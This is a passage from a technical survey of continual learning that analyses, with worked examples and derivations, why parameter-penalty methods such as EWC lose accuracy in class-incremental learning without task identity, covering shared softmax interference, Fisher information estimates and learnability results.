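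The earlier success rates depend on the fine-tuning baseline, which varies between experiments. With the task identity, fine-tuning on Split MNIST scored 84.3% in the experiment by van de Ven and colleagues, 90.3% in the one by Chaudhry and colleagues and 98.1% here. EWC's 96% share in the van de Ven experiment depends on a baseline that left 15 points to recover. When fine-tuning already scores 98%, a penalty has so little accuracy left to recover that the benchmark can no longer show whether it works.

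### What else changes between the settings

These comparisons hold the data and the hidden layers constant, but most of them change both the information given at test time and the output layer used during training. A low score without the task identity could therefore come from training with a shared softmax, from the harder problem at test time, or from both.

Farquhar and Gal ran a variant that supplied task identity only at test time. They trained the network exactly as in the single-head test, with all ten digits competing, but at test time they set the outputs for every digit outside the correct task to zero before choosing the most probable one. Under this rule the penalty methods did as well as the replay methods, on both the digits and the clothing images. The network that fails at the ten-way choice can therefore still choose between the two classes within a task, and withholding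 task identity at test time is enough to make it fail.

In this experiment, masking could hide damage caused by training with a shared head. If later tasks lower the scores for 0 and 1 by the same amount, their ranking does not change. Masking also hides the lack of a learned boundary between a 1 and a 2. The comparison covered only methods with some form of protection, so it does not show how well an unprotected network would have done or how much of the success was due to the penalty.

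The domain-incremental results of van de Ven and colleagues offer another partial check, because the tasks share their outputs but the model need not identify which task an image belongs to. On Split MNIST, fine-tuning scored 60.13%, EWC 63.03%, SI 66.94%, LwF 71.18% and joint training 98.59%. EWC closed about 8% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, and LwF about 29%. These shares are larger than in the class-incremental setting but far smaller than with separate heads. Much of the penalties' advantage therefore disappears when the tasks share their outputs and the task identity is missing, even though the number of classes stays fixed.

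The studies also differ in how they set the strength of the penalty. Lesort and colleagues chose the strength that maximised accuracy with separate heads and reused it for the single head, where another value might have worked better. Chaudhry and colleagues also report the same strengths for both settings. Masana and colleagues used only the current task's data, as a real system would have to. They first measured how well fine-tuning could do on the new task, then searched for a strength that balanced learning that task against protecting earlier ones. De Haan and colleagues tuned for each setting separately. Parameter penalties fell far short of joint training or replay under every procedure where that comparison is available, so a poor choice of strength cannot explain the general result. It can change the kind of failure, from losing the old classes to not learning the new ones, and it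 may explain part of the spread in scores between studies.

Finally, a high score with task identity is less impressive than it seems. Van de Ven and colleagues divided the available parameters equally among the tasks and trained a small separate network on each. For Split MNIST they used five networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. Together these had about 444,000 parameters, slightly fewer than the 478,000 of the single large network with ten outputs. For CIFAR-100 the tasks shared the frozen convolutional layers, and each had its own two hidden layers of 400 units. The separate networks scored 99.57% on Split MNIST and 76.83% on CIFAR-100. Only LwF and BI-R did better on either dataset, and their lead on Split MNIST was at most 0.04 percentage points.

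The authors consider separate networks a better lower reference than fine-tuning when the task identity is known, because a method can beat fine-tuning just by keeping the tasks from interfering. To beat separate networks, it has to use what it learned in one task to improve another. EWC is half a point below the separate networks on both datasets, so by this standard it gains nothing.

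## Mathematical arguments about classes that are never seen together

Lesort and colleagues argue that a penalty method would fail without the task identity even if it preserved everything the network had learned about the old classes, because that knowledge gives the network no reliable way to tell the old classes from the new ones.

### The comparison that no stage of training makes

Lesort and colleagues divide the network into two parts. The hidden layers turn an image $x$ into a list of features, $\phi(x;\theta)$. The output layer holds a list of weights $A_c$ for each class $c$, and the logit of that class is the dot product of the two lists, $\langle \phi(x;\theta), A_c\rangle$. The network chooses the class with the highest logit, so it classifies an image of class $i$ correctly only if

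$$\langle \phi(x;\theta), A_i\rangle > \langle \phi(x;\theta), A_j\rangle \quad\text{for every other class } j.$$

When a second task follows a first, both the image and the rival class $j$ can be old or new, which gives four kinds of inequality:

| Image | Rival class | What makes the inequality hold |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Training on the old task, then the penalty |
| New | New | Training on the new task |
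| New | Old | Training on the new task, if the old classes compete in the softmax |
| Old | New | Nothing |

Lesort and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the penalty perfectly preserves the comparisons among old classes. The network can still misclassify an old image as a new class. While it trains on the old task, it has not yet learned the new class's weights, which do not even exist yet if the output layer expands with each task. By the time it learns them, the old image is no longer available. The network never computes the old image's score for the new class while learning that class, so nothing keeps that score below the score for the image's own class.

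In Split MNIST, each of the ten digits can be mistaken for any of the other nine, which gives 90 pairs of a true class and a wrong class. When the test provides the task identity, the model only has to distinguish the 10 pairs that lie within a task. In another 40 pairs, the wrong class was introduced after the true class, and a penalty method never trains the model on those comparisons.

### A worked example with four points

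Lesort and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example small enough to check by hand. The features are two fixed coordinates, and each class has a single data point. In the first task, class 0 has the point $X_0=[-1,1]$ and class 1 has $X_1=[1,1]$. Training finds the weights $A_0=[-1,0]$ and $A_1=[1,0]$. To get a score, multiply the matching coordinates and add the results:

$$\langle X_0,A_0\rangle = (-1)(-1)+(1)(0) = 1, \qquad \langle X_0,A_1\rangle = (-1)(1)+(1)(0) = -1.$$

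$X_0$ and $X_1$ each score higher on their own class, with $X_1$ scoring 1 on class 1 and $-1$ on class 0. The example then freezes $A_0$ and $A_1$, which is the strongest protection possible.

The second task brings $X_2=[0,-2]$ for class 2 and $X_3=[-3,-2]$ for class 3. Training finds $A_2=[1,2]$ and $A_3=[-1,3]$, which separate the new points. $X_2$ scores $-4$ on class 2 and $-6$ on class 3, while $X_3$ scores $-7$ on class 2 and $-3$ on class 3. The old weights have not moved, but the old point $X_0$ now has a new rival:

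$$\langle X_0,A_3\rangle = (-1)(-1)+(1)(3) = 4.$$

It scores 1 on its own class and 4 on class 3, so the classifier gets it wrong. Lesort and colleagues stop at this error, but the full set of scores is worse:

| Point | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Choice among all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_0$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | Class 3 |
| $X_1$ | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Class 2 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | Tie between classes 0 and 1 |
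| $X_3$ | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | Class 0 |

The classifier mislabels all four points. When it is given the task identity, it compares only the two scores from the correct task and labels all four correctly.

The second task trained the new classes only against each other. Training all four classes together would have corrected the higher scores that $X_2$ and $X_3$ get on the old classes, but it would not necessarily have fixed the old points. For example, if $A_0$ and $A_1$ stay frozen and $A_2=[0,-2]$ and $A_3=[-3,-1]$, both new points score highest on their own classes, $X_2$ with 4 and $X_3$ with 11. But $X_0$ scores 2 on class 3 and only 1 on its own class, so it is still misclassified.

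Changing $A_3$ to $[-2,-1.5]$ classifies all four points correctly, so a solution exists that leaves the old weights unchanged. But training on the new points favours the solution that misclassifies $X_0$, because their total classification loss is 0.16 with that solution and 0.35 with the correct one.

### Features that neither task requires

A real network also has to learn its features, which adds another difficulty. Lesort and colleagues give an example in which the first task is to tell white cats from black cats and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough for both. A penalty can preserve the features that detect colour, but neither task requires a feature that separates a white cat from a white dog. If the two animals produce the same features, any output layer gives them the same logits and cannot tell them apart. Joint training on all four classes would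 have forced the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs.

A feature can also become useful only after the old task has ended. Stripes don't help a network separate tigers from zebras, because both animals have them. If the next task is to separate bees from ladybirds, stripes help a great deal, so the network learns to detect them and gives them a large weight in the score for bees. A tiger may then get a high score as a bee. Lesort and colleagues call this the feature selection problem and suggest that it might explain why networks tend to forget more when tasks share features. They also point to the extreme case of one class per task, in which a classifier has nothing to discriminate and so learns nothing worth protecting.

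Lesort's doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning* (2020), gives a longer version of the argument. It shows that these problems also arise when some classes recur in later stages, as long as two groups of classes never appear in the same stage.

### Choosing the task and choosing within it

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, express the missing comparison as a probability. For class $j$ of task $k$,

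$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k \mid x) = P(\text{task } k \mid x)\; P(\text{class } j \mid x, \text{task } k).$$

Task-incremental learning needs only the last factor, the probability of the class within its task, because the task is given and so has probability one. The formula applies to any trained classifier that outputs class probabilities, even one with no component that predicts the task. Adding the probabilities of a task's classes gives the probability of the task, and dividing a class's probability by that sum gives its probability within the task.

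The derivation assumes that every image belongs to exactly one class and one task. A photograph of a cat beside a dog would break this assumption if cats and dogs came in different tasks, because it would belong to both. If dogs reappear in a later dataset, Kim and colleagues count the new pictures as extra data for the task that introduced dogs.

They measure each part by its cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which gives their first bound:

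$$\text{if } H_{\text{task}} \le \delta \text{ and } H_{\text{within}} \le \varepsilon, \text{ then } H_{\text{class}} \le \delta + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 0.99 within its task but gives the right task a probability of only 0.2. The overall probability of the right class is then 0.198, and the loss is $1.61 + 0.01 = 1.62$. Choosing perfectly within the task would reduce the loss by only 0.01. A product of two probabilities cannot exceed either of them, so a network with a low class-incremental loss must be good at both identifying the task and choosing the class within it.

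Accuracy works in much the same way. A network that picks the right class within the task for 99% of images and identifies the right task for 20% will classify about $0.99 \times 0.20 = 19.8\%$ correctly if the two kinds of error are independent. If they are not, the result still lies between 19% and 20%, because a correct answer requires both parts to be right. EWC's two scores on Split MNIST in the comparison by van de Ven and colleagues fit this pattern, although they come from networks with different output layers.

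Kim and colleagues also connect the choice of task with out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a model has learned. Give each task $k$ a detector that outputs the probability $d_k$ that an image belongs to that task. Dividing by the sum of all the outputs turns the detectors into a task prediction:

$$P(\text{task } k \mid x) = \frac{d_k}{\sum_m d_m}.$$

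They prove that the loss of this task prediction goes to zero as the detectors' losses do, and that a good task prediction provides a good detector for every task. But small errors add up as tasks accumulate. If every detector gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the right task's detector outputs 0.9 and each of the others outputs 0.1. After normalisation, the right task's probability is $0.9/1.3$, or 69%, with five tasks, and $0.9/2.8$, or 32%, with twenty.

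According to Kim and colleagues, penalty methods predict the task poorly because they train on each task without considering inputs from outside it. A later paper, *Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), narrows the requirement so that a class-incremental model only needs to tell each task from the other tasks it has learned. A digit classifier, for example, does not need to reject a photograph of a shoe. This helps less than it seems to, because while a network trains on 0s and 1s, an 8 is as unfamiliar to it as a shoe.

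One method in the 2022 experiments, HAT, forgets almost nothing, so its errors in choosing the task can be studied almost separately from forgetting. It uses masks to stop later training from changing the parameters that matter to earlier tasks. On Split MNIST it scored 99.9% with the task identity and 81.9% without it. On CIFAR-100 in twenty tasks it scored 85.0% with the task identity and 25.6% without it. By the same reasoning as above, HAT must have picked the right task for between 26% and 41% of the CIFAR-100 images, so preventing almost all forgetting was not enough for high accuracy without the task identity.

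The usual score for detectors, the area under the ROC curve, does not determine class-incremental accuracy. It measures how often a detector ranks an image from its own task above an outside image, but not whether different detectors use the same scale. Kim and colleagues rescaled the outputs of a version of LwF, which they grouped with the replay methods, on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. The average detection score fell from 88.3 to 87.1, but class-incremental accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. They attribute this to LwF's strong bias towards later tasks, which the rescaling reduced. Each task's detector is therefore useful only if its outputs are comparable with those of the others.

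### Not guaranteed is weaker than impossible

The inequality argument establishes that a penalty cannot *ensure* that an old image's own class ranks above a new class. Lesort and colleagues sometimes overstate this, writing that penalty methods cannot learn to separate classes from different tasks, or that training cannot change such an inequality if it is false when the new task starts. Training on the new task changes the weights of the new classes and often the features as well, so it can make the inequality true or false, but nothing in the training process shows which has happened.

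Sometimes the result is good, as when HAT scored 81.9% on Split MNIST without storing images or training to compare digits from different tasks. Guessing among the five tasks at random would have given it about 20%. The features that distinguish a 2 from a 3 evidently also respond differently to a 2 and a 7 often enough to be useful. How often this happens depends on the data and the network, and cannot be predicted from the inequalities alone.

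Lesort's thesis tries to close the gap with two lemmas. According to the first, if some flat boundary separates two bounded sets of points, no algorithm without access to one of the sets can verify that a proposed boundary separates them, because other boundaries also keep the known set on one side without separating the two. The second lemma is the same claim for learned features. Lesort concludes that the network cannot learn the boundary. But both lemmas are about verification, and a network can have a correct boundary that it cannot verify, as the weights $[-2,-1.5]$ in the four-point example show.

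### A perfect penalty

The thesis limits its main proposition to a memory that "does not model the past distribution". Much depends on this condition. Consider the average classification loss on the $N$ old examples, computed with all classes competing, including the new ones:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\ \text{old}} \log p(y \mid x;\theta).$$

The old examples are fixed, so the loss on them depends only on the parameters. If a method could store this loss as a function of $\theta$, adding it to the loss on the new task with a suitable weight would give exactly the loss of joint training. The stored function would be a parameter penalty, and the method would use no old images while training on the new task. Therefore, no theorem can rule out all parameter penalties. The negative results apply to penalties that carry too little information about the old data.

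The four-point example shows what carrying enough would involve. Let a new class have the weights $[a,b]$ while $A_0$ and $A_1$ stay frozen. The old point $X_0$ scores $-a+b$ on the new class and $X_1$ scores $a+b$. Both points score 1 on their own classes, so they stay correct if

$$-a+b < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad a+b < 1.$$

These conditions involve only weights, so a penalty could enforce them. They allow $[0,-2]$ and $[-2,-1.5]$ and exclude all the new weights that misclassified an old point. But the coefficients of $a$ and $b$ are the coordinates of $X_0$ and $X_1$, so storing the conditions amounts to storing the old data.

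A shorter summary is sometimes enough. Suppose the features are fixed and training uses squared error, with a target of zero for an old point's score on a new class. The old loss for the new weights $v$ is then

$$\sum_{x\ \text{old}} \langle v,x\rangle^2 = v^\top\Big(\sum_{x\ \text{old}} xx^\top\Big)v.$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column per feature, no matter how many old examples went into it. For $X_0$ and $X_1$ the expression equals $2(a^2+b^2)$. The weights $[-1,3]$ give the old points scores of 4 and 2, so the penalty is 20, the sum of the squared scores. The penalty is exact, and it covers a class that did not exist when the method computed the matrix.

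This shortcut does not work for deep networks trained with a softmax, because the features change with the parameters and the loss is not quadratic. EWC, SI and MAS replace the old loss with a quadratic penalty that keeps each parameter near its old value, with a separate weight for each parameter. The information this loses at the output layer depends on the curvature of the loss.

### How much a learner has to remember

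Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, ask how much information a learner must carry forward to avoid any forgetting. In their definition, every continual learning method passes on its current parameters and possibly other information, such as Fisher information in EWC or old examples in replay. A criterion determines which parameter settings are acceptable for each task, for instance those with a loss below a threshold. An optimal learner must finish every stage with parameters that are acceptable for all tasks so far, whichever tasks arrive.

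After the first task, many settings are acceptable, and the network holds one of them. The second task may rule out that setting and leave only a different one from the original set acceptable for both tasks. To find it, the learner needs a record that it was acceptable for the first task. Because almost any task could come next, the learner must retain the whole set of acceptable settings, apart from differences that no possible task could reveal. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory and prove that optimal continual learning requires it under fairly general conditions. The main condition is that, for any setting, some finite sequence of tasks could narrow the choice to that setting and its equivalents.

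Storing all the old images would preserve the information about which parameter settings solve the old tasks, since any setting could then be tested on them. Storing the exact old loss function would also work if a setting counts as acceptable when its loss is below a threshold. EWC keeps one acceptable setting and a penalty strength for each parameter, which together amount to a guess about the shape of the region of acceptable settings. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind such guesses usually fail badly in practice, whereas replay keeps an approximation of the old data and therefore of the region.

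They also prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard under certain conditions, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones. Their example is a linear model whose error on every example must stay below a limit. It is unconvincing because each example adds two linear inequalities, and a learner that kept them all could find a common solution quickly by linear programming. The result about memory is more directly relevant to penalty methods.

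That result holds with or without the task identity, so it cannot by itself explain why EWC succeeds on Split MNIST with the task identity and fails without it. The difference must come from the acceptable regions. With the task identity, weights are acceptable for the first task if they rank 0 and 1 correctly. Without it, they must also rank the right digit above eight others that the network has not yet seen, so the acceptable region is much smaller. A penalty that reflects only the comparison between 0 and 1 describes the larger region.

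*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022) presents another worst-case result, for probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner must reach a low error with high probability. Learning a sequence of $k$ tasks before being tested can require about $k$ times the memory of a single task. A long enough sequence of the hardest kind would therefore exceed the fixed storage of SI and merged EWC. According to the paper's discussion, worst-case bounds do not always predict practical difficulty, especially in machine learning. Real tasks often share structure, and most applications can tolerate some loss of accuracy.

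### When class-incremental learning is possible

In *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) study when a learner can solve the class-incremental problem given enough data. They first prove that a learner can do well on each task among its own classes without learning the combined problem. In the four-point example, the classifier labels every point correctly when choosing among the classes of that point's task, but incorrectly when choosing among all the classes.

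They then require each task's model to also reject inputs from outside the task. The class-incremental error goes to zero as the data grow if each model can learn to do this, later training does not damage earlier models, the tasks do not overlap, and the network is flexible enough to fit everything. For equally weighted tasks, the bound on the error is multiplied by the number of tasks, so the guarantee weakens as the sequence gets longer. The solution can also depend on the order of the tasks, unless the learner has some old examples to treat as outside inputs.

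Kim and colleagues conclude that class-incremental learning is learnable, relying on earlier work for the claim that a model can learn to reject outside inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection. That claim holds only under certain conditions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derive a necessary condition for learning this task and prove that it cannot be learned in several scenarios, although they find that some of the assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) turn several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability from uniform, where one number of examples must be enough for every allowed case, to non-uniform, where the number can depend on the case.

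In *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) prove that discriminative models, which learn to separate classes directly, cannot be optimal in class-incremental learning, whereas generative models, which learn what each class looks like, can. Discriminative networks do well under joint training, so the problem comes from using them on classes that never arrive together. Generative classifiers avoid this problem because they compare classes only at test time. One such classifier came close to joint training in the comparison by van de Ven and colleagues.

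## Mathematical arguments about gradients and curvature at a shared output layer

If a method could store the old loss exactly as a function of the parameters, using that loss as the penalty would match joint training. EWC approximates the old loss, and its derivation shows where the approximation loses information about the old classes.

### EWC as approximate Bayesian updating

Bayesian learning treats the parameters $\theta$ as uncertain. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over $\theta$ before any data arrive. The data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to parameters that explain the data well. Suppose the data of task B, $D_B$, arrive after those of task A, $D_A$. By Bayes' rule,

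$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A).$$

The first term on the right is the classification loss on B with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior after task A, which serves as the prior for task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote the last term as $\log p(D_B)$, and Aich repeats that form. Huszár (2017) corrects it in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. The two datasets are independent only for a given $\theta$, and since $\theta$ is unknown, seeing A changes the probability of B. Neither version of the term depends on $\theta$, so the error has no effect on training.

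So far nothing is approximate. Expanding the second term in the same way gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(D_A \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

The parameters that maximise the exact posterior are the solution of joint training, with the prior acting as weight decay. For class-incremental learning, this holds only if all the output units are active from the start. In Split MNIST with ten active units, the probability of class 0 for an image of a 0 has all ten logits in its denominator. The exact posterior after the first stage therefore gives a low probability to any parameters that would make an image of a 0 score highly as an 8. If the output layer expands with each task, the first stage has no score for 8, so even the exact posterior contains no information about this comparison. Van de Ven and colleagues kept all ten units active,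 so exact updating would have recovered joint training in their experiment. EWC barely beat fine-tuning there, probably because of its approximations to the posterior.

Storing an exact posterior over hundreds of thousands of parameters is not feasible. EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the negative log posterior with a parabola around its lowest point $\theta^*_A$. The slope there is zero, so the first term that depends on $\theta$ is quadratic:

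$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*_A)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*_A) + \text{constant}.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*_A$ and is narrow in directions of high curvature.

Three more simplifications lead to the usual penalty. If the network predicts task A almost perfectly, the Hessian is close to $N_A F$ plus the curvature of the prior, where $N_A$ is the number of examples and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. EWC ignores the prior term. It also keeps only the diagonal of $F$, because the full matrix for the 478,000-parameter network that van de Ven's group used on Split MNIST would have about 228 billion entries. Finally, it replaces $N_A$ with a tunable strength $\lambda$.

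From the third task on, EWC in its original form keeps a separate penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the parameters reached after training on that task. Huszár shows that this counts early tasks more than once. For example, a network might have a single parameter $\theta$, with a loss of $\frac12\theta^2$ on task A and $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ on task B. Training on B with the penalty from A ends at 0.5, which minimises the sum of the two losses. That sum equals $(\theta-0.5)^2$ plus a constant, so during the third task the penalty should pull towards 0.5. Separate penalties anchored at 0 and 0.5 pull towards 0.25 instead, because they count task A twice: the value 0.5 already reflects it.

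Repeating the Laplace approximation correctly gives a single penalty that adds up the curvatures and is anchored at the latest parameters, where Maltoni and Lomonaco also anchor theirs. Keeping separate penalties favours the earliest tasks through double-counting, though Huszár notes that tuning can hide this bias by giving later tasks a larger $\lambda$. The bias cannot explain why networks fail without task identity, because those networks assign almost every image to the latest task. Merging the penalties also made almost no difference without task identity in the 2026 comparison by de Haan and colleagues.

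### How new examples lower the scores of old classes

The penalty has to work against the gradient of the new task's loss, and a shared softmax changes that gradient. Let $h$ be the list of features that the last hidden layer produces for an image, and $w_k$ the output weights of class $k$, so that the logit is $z_k = \langle w_k, h\rangle$. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the true class $c$ and 0 for all others. The loss is

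$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - y_k)\,h.$$

A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w_k$ by $-\eta(p_k-y_k)h$. During the second stage of Split MNIST, every image is a 2 or a 3, so $y_0$ is always 0 and the step on each image changes the weights for class 0 by $-\eta\,p_0 h$. Since $p_0$ is positive, each step lowers that image's score for class 0.

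The step also affects images that are no longer available. For an image with features $h'$, it changes the score for class 0 by $-\eta\,p_0\langle h, h'\rangle$. Networks for this benchmark usually have rectified linear units, whose outputs are never negative, so $\langle h,h'\rangle$ is never negative either. An image of a 2 can therefore only lower the score for class 0 on a real 0, or leave it unchanged, through its effect on the output weights. The same update raises the score for class 2 on every image that shares active features with the new one, including real 0s.

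Suppose that at the start of the second stage the network gives an image of a 2 a probability of 0.60 for class 0, 0.39 for class 1 and 0.01 shared equally among the other eight. A gradient step on this image then adds about $0.999\,\eta h$ to the weights for class 2 and subtracts $0.60\,\eta h$ and $0.39\,\eta h$ from those for classes 0 and 1. The ten changes always sum to zero, so decreases for the two old classes balance almost all of the increase for class 2.

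The push weakens as $p_0$ falls and nearly stops once $p_0$ is close to zero for the new images. The same push is necessary in joint training, because an image of a 2 should not score highly as a 0. But joint training also includes images of 0s, each of which adds $\eta(1-p_0)h$ to the weights for class 0. In class-incremental learning those images are missing, so the penalty has to counter the push instead.

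With separate output layers, the loss on the second task does not depend on $z_0$, so its gradient with respect to the weights of class 0 is zero.

De Haan and colleagues write the same split for all the parameters of the network. For an image $x$ from new task B,

$$\nabla_\theta L(x) = G_B(x) + G_{A\leftarrow B}(x), \qquad G_{A\leftarrow B}(x) = \sum_{k\ \text{old}} p_k\,\nabla_\theta z_k(x).$$

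$G_B$ contains the terms for the new classes. $G_{A\leftarrow B}$ is the interference. It lowers the scores of old classes on $x$ and also affects the hidden layers, because the scores depend on them. De Haan and colleagues derive a similar split for the squared-error loss, where the multiplier is $z_k$ instead of $p_k$. With this loss, training pulls the old scores towards zero, so it raises those that are negative.

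### The Fisher information of a confident prediction

How strongly EWC resists this push at the output layer depends on the Fisher information of the output weights, which follows from the same gradient. Take the weight that connects feature $j$ to class $k$. The Fisher information averages the squared gradient over the labels that the model itself predicts. Class $k$ has probability $p_k$ and gives a squared gradient of $(1-p_k)^2h_j^2$. The other classes together have probability $1-p_k$, and each gives $p_k^2h_j^2$. The average is

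$$p_k(1-p_k)^2h_j^2 + (1-p_k)\,p_k^2h_j^2 = p_k(1-p_k)\,h_j^2.$$

This is largest when $p_k$ is one half and approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Many implementations use only the true label, which gives the so-called empirical Fisher, $(1-p_k)^2h_j^2$ for the weights of the true class. It shrinks faster still:

| Probability of the true class | Exact Fisher, divided by $h_j^2$ | Empirical Fisher, divided by $h_j^2$ |
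|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 99.9% | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) analyses the empirical version and calls the effect gradient vanishing. EWC computes importance on a task's training images right after the network has trained on them, when its confidence is highest. In the paper's example, the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, and the importance of the output weights is tiny for every class. By the chain rule, the gradients of earlier layers pass through the output layer, so the effect extends to those layers too.

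These small values are accurate for small changes, although Liu and Chang describe them as underestimates. A confident prediction's margin over the other classes can shrink slightly without increasing the loss much. But suppression can produce large changes, and the curvature at the starting point is a poor predictor of how those affect the loss.

Suppose two classes compete and the true class of an old image leads by a margin of 4.6. Its probability is $1/(1+e^{-4.6})$, or 99%, the loss is 0.01 and the curvature in the margin is 0.0099. If later training lowers the margin by 10, to $-5.4$, the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{5.4})$, an increase of about 5.4. The quadratic penalty with $\lambda=1$ is only $\frac12\times0.0099\times10^2$, or about 0.5. Other changes compare as follows:

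| Fall in the margin | True increase in the loss | Penalty with the exact Fisher | Penalty with the empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 4.6 (a tie) | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 45.4 | 12.4 | 0.12 |

The true loss stays nearly flat while the margin is positive, then rises linearly. The parabola with the exact Fisher reaches the true loss only when the margin has fallen by nearly 200. It is also symmetric, so it penalises a rise of 10 by the same 0.5 as a fall of 10, although a larger margin would slightly reduce the true loss.

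Increasing $\lambda$ reduces forgetting but can cause the intransigence that Chaudhry and colleagues measured, as a small model shows. Suppose an old and a new image have identical features, so that their scores always move together, and the old class's score starts 4.6 above the new class's on both. Training on the new image pushes this margin down with a gradient equal in size to the probability of the old class. If the old image were present, it would push back with a gradient equal in size to the probability of the new class, and the two would balance when the scores were tied. With EWC at $\lambda=1$, the new image's gradient and the penalty balance only after the margin has fallen by about 7.2, which leaves the old image's true class with a probability of 7%. At $\lambda=100$, the margin falls by only about 1, and the network still gives the new image's true class a probability of less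 than 3%.

In this model, the value of $\lambda$ that gives the right balance depends on the network's confidence. It is about 2.5 if the probability started at 90%, 11 if it started at 99% and 72 if it started at 99.9%. A real network has examples at all these confidence levels but uses a single $\lambda$ for them.

The same calculation applies when comparing an old image with a class that arrives later. If all ten units are active in the first stage, the network may assign class 8 a probability of 0.1% for an image of a 0. The exact Fisher for the weights of class 8 is then about $0.001\,h_j^2$, so these weights can change almost freely when the 8s arrive. The exact posterior would rule out parameters that make the network classify a 0 as an 8. The Gaussian approximation discards most of that constraint, because the constraint only matters far from $\theta^*_A$.

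Low confidence has the opposite effect, so the examples that the network fits worst contribute most to the penalty. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, proves that, under mild conditions, an example's weight in the empirical Fisher shrinks in proportion to the square of its remaining error. Wiest also trained small two-class networks on 512 points and mislabelled 5% of them. These points supplied 78% of the total importance, averaged over 20 runs. When Wiest divided each point's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient, the mislabelled points' share fell to about 5%.

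Equal weighting brings a moderate gain in practice. With a pretrained image model on ImageNet-R, a dataset of 200 classes, it raised final accuracy from 64.2% to 66.2%, while joint training reached 82.0%. It made no clear difference on a sequence of language tasks. The uneven weights are a defect of the empirical Fisher, but correcting them leaves the penalty quadratic.

The original EWC experiments provided evidence of the underlying problem. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single Atari game and then added random noise to its parameters. Noise confined to directions with zero Fisher information should have left the score unchanged, but it did as much harm as noise spread over all parameters that was smallest where the Fisher information was large. They concluded that their method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant".

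MAS avoids the vanishing because it measures the sensitivity of the raw outputs, without a softmax. According to Liu and Chang, however, its importance for the weights of class $k$ grows with the absolute size of the logit, so a class with a large negative score gets strong protection even though its probability is practically zero. They call this redundant protection.

This stiffness may not be entirely redundant in a shared output layer. It holds down the score for 8 on images of 0s, as the final test requires, but it also makes the 8s harder to learn. The two effects may largely offset each other. In the experiments of Masana and colleagues, MAS and EWC ended within a point of each other without the task identity.

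### Better estimates of the curvature

If poor curvature estimates caused the failure, better ones should reduce it. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five ways of computing the Fisher diagonal. These were the exact calculation on all the training data, the exact calculation on 500 random images, a version using one label per image drawn from the model's predictions, a version using only the true label, and a batched shortcut. Papers on EWC rarely specify which method they use. The shortcut adds the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. Two popular software libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it, so it is probably the most common version in the literature.

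The table gives accuracy in per cent over 30 runs, with the best penalty strength for each version. All the tests were task-incremental, with a separate output layer for each task.

| How EWC computes the Fisher information | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all training images | 99.12 | 84.91 |
| Exact, 500 images | 98.93 | 84.57 |
| One sampled label per image | 99.12 | 83.77 |
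| True label only | 99.12 | 83.28 |
| True label, batches of 128 | 99.11 | 83.38 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 |

The exact calculation gains about 1.6 points over the empirical Fisher on CIFAR-10, and a sample of 500 images preserves most of the gain. The best penalty strength $\lambda$ varies much more. On Split MNIST it was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one, so van de Ven advises against copying $\lambda$ from another paper. Chaudhry and colleagues had defended the empirical Fisher by arguing that a well-trained model's predictions approach the labels, which makes the two calculations behave alike. Both approach zero, but for the true class the exact value is $p/(1-p)$ times the empirical one, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class. At 99% confidence, this ratio is 99.

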